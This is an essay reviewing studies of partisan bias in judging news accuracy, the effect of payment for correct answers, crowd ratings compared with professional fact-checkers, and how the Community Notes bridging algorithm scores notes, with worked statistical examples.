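Both teams mostly compared experiments that showed sources with experiments that didn't, and those experiments also differed in their headlines, participants and questions. Sultan and colleagues adjusted for differences between individual headlines and participants, which Pfänder and Altay could not do with averages. But the data Sultan and colleagues used came only from the United States, where a familiar newspaper's name may be an unusually good clue when the false stories come from obscure websites. Experiments that show or hide the source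 at random provide better evidence. Pfänder and Altay describe the effect in such experiments as small at best, so the estimate of 0.44 is probably too high for most settings.

### Different verdicts without biased reasoning

In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto and colleagues reply to critics of their meta-analysis, which covered an older and wider set of experiments. They describe partisan bias as treating information from one's own side more charitably than information from the other. The headline data show bias by that definition, but different prior beliefs could produce it as easily as motivated reasoning could.

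Imagine two voters who read a report that a senator took a bribe. The senator's opponent had already thought there was a 0.30 chance of this, while the senator's supporter had put it at 0.05. They agree that such a report is four times likelier to appear if the charge is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, each of them should multiply the odds by four:

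Opponent: 0.30 / 0.70 × 4 = 1.71, which is a probability of 0.63

Supporter: 0.05 / 0.95 × 4 = 0.21, which is a probability of 0.17

In a headline task, the opponent would call the report accurate and the supporter would call it inaccurate. Both became more suspicious of the senator and gave the report the same weight, but the gap between them grew from 25 to 46 percentage points.

Motivated reasoning, as Kahan defines it, would change the weight the supporter gives the report. If she dismissed the report as worthless because she liked the senator, she would multiply the odds by one and stay at 0.05. She would call the report inaccurate whether or not she reasoned this way, so researchers could not tell from her answer in a headline task how she had reasoned.

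Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this problem affects the two most common experiments on the subject. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary whether its conclusion is one the reader would like. In the other, they vary which party endorses a piece of information. Both changes affect whether people want the information to be true, but also how well it fits what they already believe.

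An experiment Kahan published in 2013 shows the difficulty. He told some people that those who accept climate change score higher on the CRT, and told others that climate sceptics do. People on the left and right each thought the test more valid when told that their own side scored higher, and this difference was largest among people with high CRT scores. Kahan saw this as motivated reasoning. But someone who has long believed that climate sceptics ignore evidence also has an honest reason to doubt a test on which sceptics score as more open-minded.

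It can be reasonable to distrust a report that contradicts what one has learned, so even if the supporter gave the report less weight than the opponent did, that alone would not prove a motive. *Reasoning about climate change* (2023) cites research in which the link between reflection and partisan bias disappeared once the researchers adjusted for prior beliefs. Reflective people had relied more on what they already believed.

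Differences in prior beliefs offer another explanation for motivated reflection in headline experiments. Reflective people may compare a headline more carefully with what they know, and reflective Democrats and Republicans know different things. Sultan and colleagues did not measure prior beliefs, so they could not test this. The same explanation could also account for results that *Pro‐Science Beliefs* (2025) summarises, in which the most reflective liberals and conservatives were furthest apart on topics such as evolution and stem cell research.

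Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, accepts that the distinction matters and has suggested a way to test it. It argues that if people fit evidence to their group's position, they should divide along party lines even on new issues on which they have no real prior beliefs, whereas if they only fit evidence to existing beliefs, there is no reason to expect this division. But few political claims are so new that people have no related beliefs. Prior beliefs may also have a partisan origin, if people formed them by accepting whatever suited their side.

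### What payment for correct answers changes

Another approach is to change people's motives and see whether their judgments change too. If partisans disagree only because they know different things, a reward for accuracy should not reduce their disagreement. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, which reports four experiments with 3,364 Americans. Participants judged 16 headlines, half true and half false, including an invented story that the White House chef had quit because Trump ate only fast food. Some participants were promised up to a dollar for correct answers.

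The first experiment had 462 participants, who judged eight congenial and eight uncongenial headlines. Without payment, they called 1.91 more congenial headlines true than uncongenial ones, on average. With payment, the difference fell by 31% to 1.31, and the average number of correct answers rose from 10.4 to 11.0 out of 16.

Most of this change came from true headlines that favoured the other party. People accepted 38% of them without payment and 52% with it. Combining the four experiments, Rathje and colleagues found that payment raised belief in these headlines by 0.47 standard deviations and belief in true headlines that favoured people's own party by 0.17. It did not significantly change belief in false headlines, whichever party they favoured. This fits Pfänder and Altay's view that partisans are too suspicious of the other side's news.

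Jay Van Bavel, a psychologist on the team, has proposed an identity-based model of political belief, in which people's wish to be accurate can conflict with their wish to belong to their group and think well of it. Rathje and colleagues argue that payment strengthened the wish to be accurate. They criticise accounts that give partisanship a minor role compared with reflection or inattention, because political ideology and payment were among the best predictors of performance in their data. But the intervals around those estimates were wide and overlapped, so the ranking is uncertain.

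Their second experiment tested the conflict between goals more directly. Some people earned money for predicting which headlines their own party would like, and then judged whether the headlines were true. Overall, this task reduced discernment, but it left partisan bias almost unchanged (1.76, compared with 1.72 among people who had no incentive). That does not fit the idea that thinking about one's party biases judgment toward it. The extra question may instead have distracted people from accuracy, as the sharing question did in Epstein and colleagues' work.

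Pennycook and Rand could reply that payment made lazy people work harder. Paid participants did spend slightly longer on each headline (0.16 standard deviations). But when Bago and colleagues gave people more time to think, belief in false headlines fell and belief in true ones hardly changed, whereas payment raised belief in true headlines and hardly changed belief in false ones. If payment works by increasing effort, it seems to increase a different kind, such as setting aside a first reaction of dislike or looking more carefully at the name of the outlet. When Rathje and colleagues removed the outlets' names, the effects of payment looked smaller, but the experiment was too small to show whether the difference was due to chance.

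Payment might also change only what people report. Someone who distrusts fact-checkers could still guess their verdicts to earn the money. To address this, the fourth experiment included an unpaid group. These participants read that most people value accuracy and that sharing false content harms a person's reputation, and expected feedback on their answers. Their acceptance of true uncongenial headlines rose from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% among paid participants. Few people in the experiments admitted to giving answers they did not believe.

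This means guesswork alone is unlikely to explain the whole effect, but participants in the unpaid condition also had a reason to give the official answer, because they expected feedback. The message did not significantly improve overall discernment or reduce partisan bias, so it reproduced only part of the effect of payment.

Participants may also be doing what political scientists call cheerleading. An unpaid participant may know that a story about an opponent is true but call it false to support their party. Payment would then reveal what the person already believed, and some of the partisan gap in headline experiments would not reflect a difference in belief.

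Payment also narrowed the gap between conservatives and liberals. Unpaid conservatives got 9.3 answers right and unpaid liberals 10.9. Paid conservatives got 10.1, which closed about half of the gap. However, this compares paid conservatives with unpaid liberals. Liberals also improved when paid, so the gap shrank by less than half when both groups were paid.

### The gap that money does not close

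People may set aside partisan bias more easily when judging claims they have heard before. To study unfamiliar claims, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, wrote 20 short messages about little-known findings from academic journals. Each finding suited either liberals or conservatives, and the researchers reversed half of them to make them false. Across three experiments, 1,344 Americans judged the messages.

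In Stein and colleagues' first experiment, participants without an incentive accepted 68% of congenial true messages and 40% of uncongenial ones. Participants who gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each mistake accepted 66% and 47%. Across true and false messages, payment reduced the partisan gap by 33.5%. The second experiment raised the stakes to $1.50 per answer, and the gap shrank by only 21.6%. The remaining bias cost participants an average of $7.20 in possible earnings.

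The third experiment tested whether people were guessing along party lines when they had no idea of the answer. Participants could always call a message false and lose nothing. In one version, they stood to lose three times as much for accepting a false message as they would gain for accepting a true one, so an unsure person should have called the message false. The partisan gap was still large, which suggests that many people were confident in their mistaken answers.

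Stein and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement was sincere. Their result does not show whether those sincere beliefs came from prior knowledge or from motivated reasoning, since people who reason toward the answer they prefer usually don't notice themselves doing it. Although the messages were new, a participant could still judge a finding about immigration from years of earlier news on the subject.

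Paying raters therefore does not cleanly separate the causes of the gap. The part that disappears may reflect motive, effort and cheerleading, while the part that remains may reflect prior beliefs and motives too strong for payment to override. This matters little when averaging ratings from equal numbers of each party, but it matters to anyone who wants individual raters to be less partisan. A reward could make raters try harder to be fair, but it would not correct beliefs they formed from years of one-sided news.

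### Tests that separate beliefs from wishes

Some experiments measure or control prior beliefs directly. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, asked 501 people how likely 16 political statements were to be true. After each answer, participants saw the word "TRUE" or "FALSE", which they knew was right two times out of three. Later they judged the statements again. The researchers could then compare each new belief with the one that Bayes' rule required, which was 75% for a person who began at 60% and saw "TRUE".

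People with higher CRT scores ended closer to the correct answer. They also responded a little more than low scorers to politically welcome signals and less to unwelcome ones. Tappin and colleagues found that this apparent motivated reflection came mostly from low scorers, who reacted too strongly to unwelcome signals and too weakly to welcome ones, so high scorers were more partisan only by comparison. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that reflection always makes people less fair. However, it used one-word signals of known reliability, which leave little room for the clever excuses Kahan has in mind.

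Other tests have found signs of motivated reasoning. In the 2016 presidential election, people could want one candidate to win while expecting the other to, so researchers could test the effects of desire and expectation separately. *The Heart Trumps the Head* (2017) reports that people gave more weight to information that favoured the result they wanted, whether or not it agreed with what they had expected. Prior beliefs alone would not produce this pattern.

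In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) describe an experiment by Thaler (2024) in which participants estimated a number, giving a value they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message that the true number was higher or lower than their estimate, and judged whether the message was reliable. Because they considered both directions equally likely, the direction gave them no reason to trust or distrust the message. Participants still tended to trust messages that moved them toward the belief they preferred.

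Politically motivated reasoning does not appear in every test. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022) found that Republicans and Democrats were equally good at interpreting numerical information about the pandemic, although the researchers had expected each side to misread unwelcome results. They suggest that earlier studies may not have separated people's factual beliefs from their political identity.

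Little and Nunnari designed a test using ordinary political information rather than artificial signals. It relied on the principle that the order of two pieces of evidence should not affect an unbiased person's final belief. For each of a set of real American ballot propositions, participants saw reasons for or against it and learned which party's politicians supported it, with the order of the two randomized. If party loyalty distorted how people read the reasons, an endorsement should have had more influence when it came first.

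Endorsements from a participant's own party had more than twice the influence of a favourable reason, but they worked no better at the start than at the end. People also rated reasons as more convincing when they matched their own party's position. Earlier researchers often treated this as a sign of motivated reasoning, but it could also come from an honest belief that one's party tends to support good policies.

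The result changed in a second experiment, in which Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition, with no information about parties. People who learned their side only after reading the evidence were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition if they had to defend it than if they had to attack it. The difference was nearly 12% among people who knew their side from the beginning. Knowing their side in advance seems to have affected how they took in the evidence.

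These experiments concern support for policies, not the accuracy of news, so they do not rule out motivated reasoning about headlines. They do suggest that the setting matters. Someone rating headlines for a survey only has to evaluate them, while someone publicly correcting an opponent's post may already be preparing to argue.

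## Panels of ordinary readers compared with professional fact-checkers

Participants in the pooled American experiments judged 68% of headlines correctly, which is too low for one of them to replace a fact-checker. A group can do much better, because people's mistakes partly cancel out when researchers average their ratings. In one well-known test, politically balanced crowds of about 20 people did almost as well as a professional fact-checker after reading only headlines and opening sentences. In another, crowds that judged popular new articles from low-quality websites did clearly worse than a professional. The two teams chose different articles, raters and scoring methods, which probably explains most of the difference in results.

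### How averaging helps, and when it backfires

Allen and Rand (2021), in *How the Wisdom of Crowds Could Fight Facebook's Fact-Checking Problem*, retell the statistician Francis Galton's 1907 account of a fair where visitors guessed an ox's weight. The guesses varied widely, but their average was within a pound of the right answer because the high and low guesses mostly cancelled out.

True-or-false verdicts can work the same way. Suppose 11 people judge a headline independently, and each has a 68% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least six of them are, and the chance of that is:

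P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.68^k × 0.32^(11 − k), for k from 6 to 11

C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. The total is 0.90, so the group is right far more often than any one member.

By the same arithmetic, a larger crowd does worse when most people are wrong. If a false story is so plausible that only 40% of people judge it correctly, the majority of an 11-person panel is right about 25% of the time. With 101 raters, this falls to about 2%. Adding raters gives a more reliable estimate of what most people think, even when most people are wrong.

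Any real set of headlines includes easy and hard ones, so an average accuracy of 68% can lead us to overestimate how often a majority will be right. Suppose 80% of people are right about each of 70 easy headlines and 40% are right about each of 30 hard ones, which still averages 68%. Majorities of 11 would get about 99% of the easy headlines right and 25% of the hard ones. That is 77% overall, compared with 90% if all the headlines were equally hard.

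### Mistakes that raters share

On a hard headline, raters go wrong together. The correlation r between two raters' errors measures how far they do so. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. A crowd of n raters is then only as accurate as a smaller number of independent raters:

Effective size = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

If r = 0.2, a crowd of 26 is worth 26 / 6, or about four independent raters.

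The formula follows from splitting each rater's error into a part that all raters share and a part that is personal. If the shared part has a variance (its average squared size) of 1 and the personal part a variance of 4, one rater's error has a variance of 5. The shared part is a fifth of that, so r = 0.2. Averaging 26 raters shrinks the personal part to 4/26 but leaves the shared part at 1, for a total of 1.15. Dividing 5 by 1.15 gives 4.3, the same answer as before. Even with a million raters the total would still be about 1, so they would be equivalent to only about five independent raters.

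Careless slips, such as misreading a name, have little effect on a panel's average rating. Relying on first impressions does more harm, because people who see the same headline tend to get the same impression. If a false story has circulated widely on Facebook for a week, familiarity will push most of the panel toward "true". A vivid detail or a professional-looking photograph can do the same. Raters who stop to think might each notice a different problem with the story instead of all relying on the same few cues.

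People who invent news also try to exploit those cues. New York University researchers make this point in *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021), contrasting such people with an ox, which gains nothing by hiding its weight.

A politically balanced crowd can offset much of the error that comes from party loyalty, but balancing doesn't correct for cues that affect both sides equally, and it may miss other divisions. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analysed 212.9 million Community Notes ratings and found a second division among raters, largely independent of left and right. They interpret it as a division over trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. If they are right, a panel with equal numbers from each party could still have too many people who distrust health agencies, and those people might make the same mistakes about vaccines.

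### Articles that Facebook wanted checked

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, wanted to test crowds on the kind of material a social media company has to check. Facebook gave them 796 links. Its systems had favoured articles that were about civic or health topics, looked likely to be false or misleading, or had been widely shared. The researchers removed 299 links with no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence and 34 that no longer worked, then chose 207 of the rest at random.

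In February 2020, 1,128 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk each rated 20 of these articles. They saw only the headline and opening sentence, and half of them also saw the name of the website. The researchers averaged each person's ratings of an article on seven scales, such as how accurate, reliable and unbiased it was. The median time per article was 23.5 seconds, so few of them are likely to have looked anything up. Three professional fact-checkers read all 207 articles in full and researched their main claims.

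About 100 people rated each article, which let the researchers simulate crowds of different sizes. For a crowd of ten, they drew five Democrats and five Republicans at random for each article and averaged their ratings. They repeated this 1,000 times for each crowd size.

The three fact-checkers often disagreed. They all chose the same category (true, misleading, false or not sure) for 49.3% of the articles, and each chose a different one for 8.7%. Their accuracy ratings correlated at 0.62 on average, and at 0.56 for political articles. Allen and colleagues judged the crowd against this level of agreement.

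Among people who saw the website's name, the ratings of a crowd of eight correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average rating. This was not significantly below 0.62, the average correlation between the fact-checkers' own ratings. A crowd of 22 reached 0.66, which was significantly above 0.62. The correlations were slightly lower among people who didn't see the website's name. At the experiment's rates, ten ratings of an article cost about 90 cents.

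A second analysis tested whether the crowd could pick out the true articles. In 86% of comparisons, a crowd of 26 readers who saw the website's name gave a higher rating to an article that most of the fact-checkers had called true than to one that most had not. Crowds did worse on articles that divided the fact-checkers, with a figure between 74% and 78%, compared with 90% or more when all three agreed.

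The researchers could not check how Facebook had chosen the links, and they acknowledge that the company could have supplied easy ones to make crowdsourcing look good. They partly addressed this by applying their method to the headlines from *Lazy, not biased*. Crowds did substantially better on those headlines, so Facebook's articles were harder than those in a typical experiment.

### Whether the crowd matched a fact-checker

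The comparison between 0.66 and 0.62 flatters the crowd. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Informed Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation*, point out that Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with an average of several fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with another individual. An average is easier to agree with, because the fact-checkers' personal quirks partly cancel out in it. If three fact-checkers correlate with one another at 0.62, a crowd that correlates at 0.66 with their average should correlate with a single fact-checker at about:

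0.66 × √[(1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3] = 0.57

That is a little below 0.62 rather than a little above it. Allen and colleagues scored crowds against individual fact-checkers in an appendix, and Resnick and colleagues note that the crowds fell short of the standard in that comparison. It is fair to conclude that about 20 people giving quick ratings (23.5 seconds' work) were nearly as good as one fact-checker who had done the research, which is still impressive.

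Fact-checkers can share mistakes too, so a panel can agree with them and still be wrong. Allen and colleagues repeated the main analysis with four professional journalists, whose average rating correlated at 0.81 with that of the original three fact-checkers. This makes it unlikely that the result depended on the individual judgments of three freelancers, but it does not rule out an error common to the profession.

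### Choosing better raters

If people misjudge news because they think too little, a panel of good analytic thinkers should do better. Allen and colleagues found that crowds of 26 people with above-median scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test agreed with the fact-checkers more than crowds with lower scores. People who knew more about politics also did better. Both results held among Democrats and among Republicans. This is evidence for the lack-of-reasoning account from articles that psychologists had not picked.

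A crowd of only high CRT scorers was not significantly better than an ordinary balanced one (p = .74), and neither was a crowd with high political knowledge (p = .57). With 26 raters, the weaker raters' unrelated mistakes had mostly cancelled out. Selecting raters mainly saved money, because it roughly halved the number needed to match the agreement among fact-checkers. An earlier study of other tasks had found that mixed groups of intuitive and analytical thinkers did better than analytical thinkers alone, but Allen and colleagues found no evidence of this.

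A crowd of Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than a crowd of Republicans did, but not significantly more than a politically balanced crowd did. The main advantage of balance may be credibility. In a poll that Allen and colleagues cite, 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers were biased, and a panel of Democrats would be unlikely to reassure them. If fact-checkers lean left, some of the Democrats' agreement with them would also come from making the same errors.

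### Popular articles in their first three days

*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) tested crowds under more difficult conditions. A false story does most of its damage soon after it appears, often before any fact-checker has checked it. Each day, the researchers took the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality websites: left-leaning, right-leaning and without a clear slant. They sent the articles to professional fact-checkers and to about 90 American adults recruited through a survey firm. Everyone judged the full articles within 72 hours of publication. In total, the recruited adults made 12,883 judgments of 135 articles.

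The researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as correct. An individual fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. Crowds that decided by their most common answer were right less than 63% of the time, even when politically balanced. Crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%.

The team also trained machine-learning models to combine the crowd's answers. Most did no better than simple voting, but two reached 68%, close to the 69.4% that a fact-checker scored on the same articles. One used answers from 25 ordinary people, and the other used answers from ten people with high political knowledge. Since these were the best of several methods, they might do slightly worse on new articles.

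Godel and colleagues conclude that crowds could not match professionals and that selecting knowledgeable raters helps. For simple voting, the first conclusion is well supported, but selecting knowledgeable raters added only a point or two. This small gain is close to Allen and colleagues' finding that selection hardly improved a large crowd.

### Why the results differ

The table shows the main differences between the two studies.

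| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | From Facebook, a mix of good and bad outlets | The most popular from low-quality outlets |
| Age when rated | Often months or years | Up to 72 hours |
| What raters saw | Headline and opening sentence | Full article |
| Raters | Mechanical Turk workers | Adults from a survey firm |
| Combining answers | Average of detailed ratings | Most common verdict, or machine learning |

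Reading full articles is unlikely to explain the weaker result of Godel's raters, because it should have helped them. In *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people to see either whole articles or only the headline and opening sentence, also within 48 hours of publication. Seeing the full text made people 8.9 percentage points more likely to judge an article correctly when the source was hidden, and 5.9 points more likely when it was shown.

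The choice of articles is a better explanation. At least 46 of Allen's 207 articles came from outlets rated high for factual reporting, and a rater could get many of these right by recognizing the style of an ordinary news report. That clue helps little when every article comes from a dubious site. In Tech Policy Press, Godel's team mention unpublished research in which people were significantly better at judging mainstream articles than low-quality ones. Picking each day's most popular article may also favour stories that many readers find convincing, and those are the stories on which raters are most likely to make the same mistake.

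The age of a story could also matter. A reader who sees a story a year later may already know how it turned out, and a fact-checker can find what others have written about it. Both have less information in the first three days.

The way answers were combined may have widened the gap. Pfänder and Altay found that people in experiments with freshly collected news tended to be too credulous. If everyone is slightly too credulous, a majority vote will rate many false articles as true, but an average rating can still rank the articles correctly, and an operator can require a higher score before calling an article true. Allen and colleagues' best cutoff was slightly above the middle of the scale. A machine-learning model can learn a similar correction, which may be why two of Godel's models did better than voting.

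Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. Resnick and colleagues came closest by having one set of raters judge articles from both projects. A large balanced panel that did no research performed better than a single journalist but worse than two. This suggests that crowds can judge a broader mix of articles than Facebook's links. It does not overturn Godel's result, because the second set of articles included mainstream news and people rated them months after publication.

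### Asking raters to search first

Resnick and colleagues were mainly interested in whether research improves a panel's ratings. They showed 368 articles to Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a short quiz on the instructions and answered at least two of four political knowledge questions correctly. For each article, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives gave ratings in each of three conditions. One group only read the article. A second group also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. A third group saw links the searchers had submitted, including some from liberals and some from conservatives.

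About 15 people who had searched could predict a journalist's rating as well as a panel of three other journalists could, but even 54 people who had not searched could not match two journalists. Searching also brought liberals and conservatives closer, raising the correlation between their average ratings from 0.82 to 0.88.

Raters who looked at other people's links agreed with each other more than raters who searched for themselves, and one of them alone was usually a slightly better judge than one searcher. In groups of five, however, the searchers did better in 98.4% of the researchers' repeated samples of articles. Resnick and colleagues suspect that people who looked at the same links made the same mistakes. Searching separately made individual ratings noisier, but averaging could remove more of the noise.

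These benefits seem to conflict with the five experiments in which Aslett and colleagues found that searching made people more likely to believe false articles. Timing may be part of the reason, but belief also rose in Aslett's one experiment run months after publication. The two teams also measured different things. If searching raises belief in all articles, more people will call a false article true, yet the panel may still rank true articles above false ones. Resnick's workers also had to find and submit evidence, which may have made them search more carefully. More people failed the quiz in the search condition because its instructions were harder, so those who passed may have been more capable to begin with.

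Resnick told the University of Michigan School of Information that crowd judgments could stand in for those of journalists, but only if raters search for information first. This requirement makes his conclusion stricter than Allen and colleagues', though meeting it need not cost more. The researchers estimated that matching one journalist took eleven raters who did no research, for a total of $5.50, or four who searched, for a total of $4.

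### Evidence from other countries and a review

Arechar and colleagues' 16-country experiment on COVID-19 headlines is the widest test outside the United States. Averaging participants' accuracy ratings separated true headlines from false ones with high accuracy in every country. This is good evidence that the method does not depend on American readers or two-party politics. But the researchers had chosen the headlines, and Allen and colleagues' crowds found researcher-chosen headlines much easier than Facebook's articles. The COVID-19 falsehoods were also well known, so the results do not show that a crowd could judge a new rumour in its first few hours.

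Martel, Allen and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research in *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* and reached the conclusion in the title. In a passage quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods*, they explain that non-experts' biases and errors tend to cancel out when researchers combine their judgments. Errors cancel out only if they differ from person to person, so those that most raters share remain. Three of the review's four authors also worked on Allen and colleagues' study, the best-known positive result, so the review is not independent of it.

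Volunteer projects have also had some success. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) cites a comparison of crowd and professional fact-checking in Taiwan, which found that the two largely agreed. But agreement on claims that both have checked is not evidence about claims that volunteers left alone.

Political balance may be harder to arrange outside the United States. Allen and colleagues point out that American Democrats and Republicans are about equal in number, so neither group dominates an average rating. In a country with a large majority and a small minority, a false claim about the minority could get a high accuracy rating from a simple average because most raters believe it.

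### Raters who have to judge what they are given

In the American panel studies, researchers paid people and chose the articles for them. Allen and colleagues paid each worker a flat $2.25 for the whole survey. They offered no bonus for correct answers because rewarding agreement with fact-checkers would have exposed the crowd to the same accusations of liberal bias that fact-checkers face. Workers could rush through a difficult article but could not swap it for an easier one.

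The workers in Resnick's study could say they did not have enough information to judge an article, but they did so less than 3% of the time in every condition. One of the four journalists gave that answer for 54 articles. The journalist may have been more honest about the limits of the evidence, but because the workers were willing to answer, almost every article got a full set of ratings.

Assigning articles at random also protects a panel from manipulation. People who want to discredit a true story about their party would need the operator to happen to assign that story to enough of them. Allen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to systems where people choose what to rate, because organised groups could concentrate on the posts they care about.

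David Rand, who co-wrote the study, told ZME Science that he worried less about zealots taking over such a system than about nobody taking part. Everyone benefits when someone identifies a false story, but the person who does it gains little. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) add in *The Laziness of the Crowd* that volunteers can avoid the mental effort by leaving a difficult claim unrated, whereas participants in an experiment have to judge every item.

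## Community Notes: how ratings decide which notes appear

Community Notes relies on volunteers, who choose which posts on X to correct and which proposed notes to rate. A bridging algorithm publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This stops the larger political side from outvoting the smaller one, but it also lets either side block a correct note by rating it unhelpful. About nine in ten proposed notes never appear, and most of the false election claims that researchers collected in 2026 had no note.

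### From proposal to display

Twitter began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. A member who thinks a post is misleading can write a short note explaining why. Other members then rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful" while it is still hidden from the public. New members can only rate notes at first. They can write their own once their ratings have matched the notes' final outcomes often enough.

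X tells users that it will show a note if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. The algorithm estimates those points of view from past ratings alone. It treats two people who have often rated the same notes in opposite ways as having very different points of view, whatever their reasons for the ratings.

A note needs at least five ratings before it can get a status. The algorithm then labels it helpful, not helpful or "needs more ratings". The last label can be misleading because it covers both notes that few people have rated and notes that many people have rated but still disagree about.

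### How the algorithm scores a note

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the formula while they worked at Twitter. It treats each rating as a number (1 for helpful, 0 for not helpful and, in the current version, 0.5 for somewhat helpful) and predicts the rating that rater u will give note n:

r(u, n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i(u), the rater intercept, is higher for more lenient raters. The factors f(u) and f(n) place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoint, which in practice runs roughly from left to right. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The note intercept, i(n), is how helpful raters find the note after allowing for their leniency and viewpoint.

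The algorithm uses only the ratings and searches for the values that best reproduce them. Recommendation systems use the same method, called matrix factorisation, to find items that suit a customer's taste. Community Notes instead uses it to discount approval that comes from a shared viewpoint, and scores the note by its intercept. In the 2022 version, a note counted as helpful if its intercept was at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it was −0.08 or below.

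### A worked example

Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Ninety are on one political side, with a factor of +1, and ten are on the other, with a factor of −1. None is unusually strict or lenient, so every rater intercept is 0. The value of μ is 0.2.

The majority gives Note A an average rating of 0.9, and the minority gives it 0.1. The formula has to reproduce both averages:

0.9 = 0.2 + i(n) + f(n)

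0.1 = 0.2 + i(n) − f(n)

Adding these gives 1.0 = 0.4 + 2 × i(n), so Note A's intercept is 0.3 and its factor is 0.4. Both sides give Note B an average of 0.7, so its factor is 0 and its intercept is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

| | Majority's average | Minority's average | Overall average | Intercept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.3 | Stays hidden |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.5 | Appears |

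Note A is more popular, but only Note B appears. The size of each side makes no difference because the equations use only each side's average rating. Birdwatch originally published a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. Under that rule, Note A would narrowly fail. If 95 of the 100 raters came from the side that liked it, its overall average would rise to 0.86 and it would pass, although its intercept would still be 0.3.

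The example leaves out regularisation, a penalty on large values that stops a handful of ratings from having too much influence. The penalty is five times heavier for intercepts than for factors, which matters when only one side has rated a note. Suppose every rater so far has a factor of +1 and calls the note helpful. Their ratings are 0.8 above μ, which the formula could attribute to the note's intercept, its factor or both. The split with the smallest penalty is about 0.13 for the intercept and 0.67 for the factor. The note therefore fails, however many more people with the same viewpoint approve of it. Wojcik and colleagues accepted missing some good notes because they worried more about publicising bad ones.

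### The current rules

The basic test has changed little. Truong, Wu and colleagues report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) that a note must have an intercept above 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, so X will not publish a note that appeals too strongly to one side. Andreou and Sirivianos describe additions to the system, including a minimum margin of helpful ratings and separate models for particular topics and groups of users. All of these models still represent a person's viewpoint with a single number.

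The algorithm also removes unreliable raters. In the 2022 version, it calculated provisional results, dropped people whose early ratings had matched those results less than 66% of the time, and scored the notes again. Together, this filter and a similar one for people who had written poor notes removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings.

The filter offers some protection against low effort, because someone who clicks at random will match the results about half the time and will probably lose their influence. But if a false note sounds convincing to both sides, the filter will count against the few people who notice the error. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an argument by Alimohammadi and colleagues (2026) that relying on consensus also pressures raters in the minority to follow the majority.

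### Whether the chosen notes help readers

To find out whether bridging chose useful notes, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users who were not members of Birdwatch. Some saw a potentially misleading tweet on its own, and others saw it with a note. In December 2021, 7,387 people took part. Notes chosen by bridging made readers 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule.

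In a second survey of 15,935 people in April 2022, the reduction was 26%. This is probably the better estimate, because the researchers had used the December results to choose between algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the chosen algorithm's effect.

In the December survey, both parties also rated notes chosen by bridging as more helpful than notes chosen in other ways, by about 10 percentage points among Republicans and about 3 points among Democrats.

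People who saw a note were less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim, but they did not rate the tweet as significantly less accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers accepted the correction but still felt that the tweet expressed a larger truth. If so, studies that rely only on accuracy ratings may underestimate the effect of a correction.

Twitter also ran an experiment on its live site, randomly showing notes to some users and hiding them from others. Those who could see a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. This is good evidence of how notes affect the people who see them, although the researchers worked for Twitter. Truong and colleagues report that some later studies also found less sharing, but that the evidence is weaker for the early spread of a post and for posts by influential users.

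A high bar for publication also keeps out mistakes. Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note claiming that an MSNBC clip of a large crowd in Boston came from 2017, when it showed a "No Kings" protest that October. X never published the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a since-deleted tweet.

### Partisan volunteers

Volunteers tend to favor their own political side. *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, by Martel, Allen and colleagues, cites a 2022 study by Allen, Martel and Rand, which found that people in such systems were more likely to flag posts from the other side and to rate fact-checks from their own side highly. Andreou and Sirivianos found the same tendency among note writers on a much larger scale. In data from June 2026, 71.2% of notes leaned toward their writer's side, compared with the 50% expected by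 chance.

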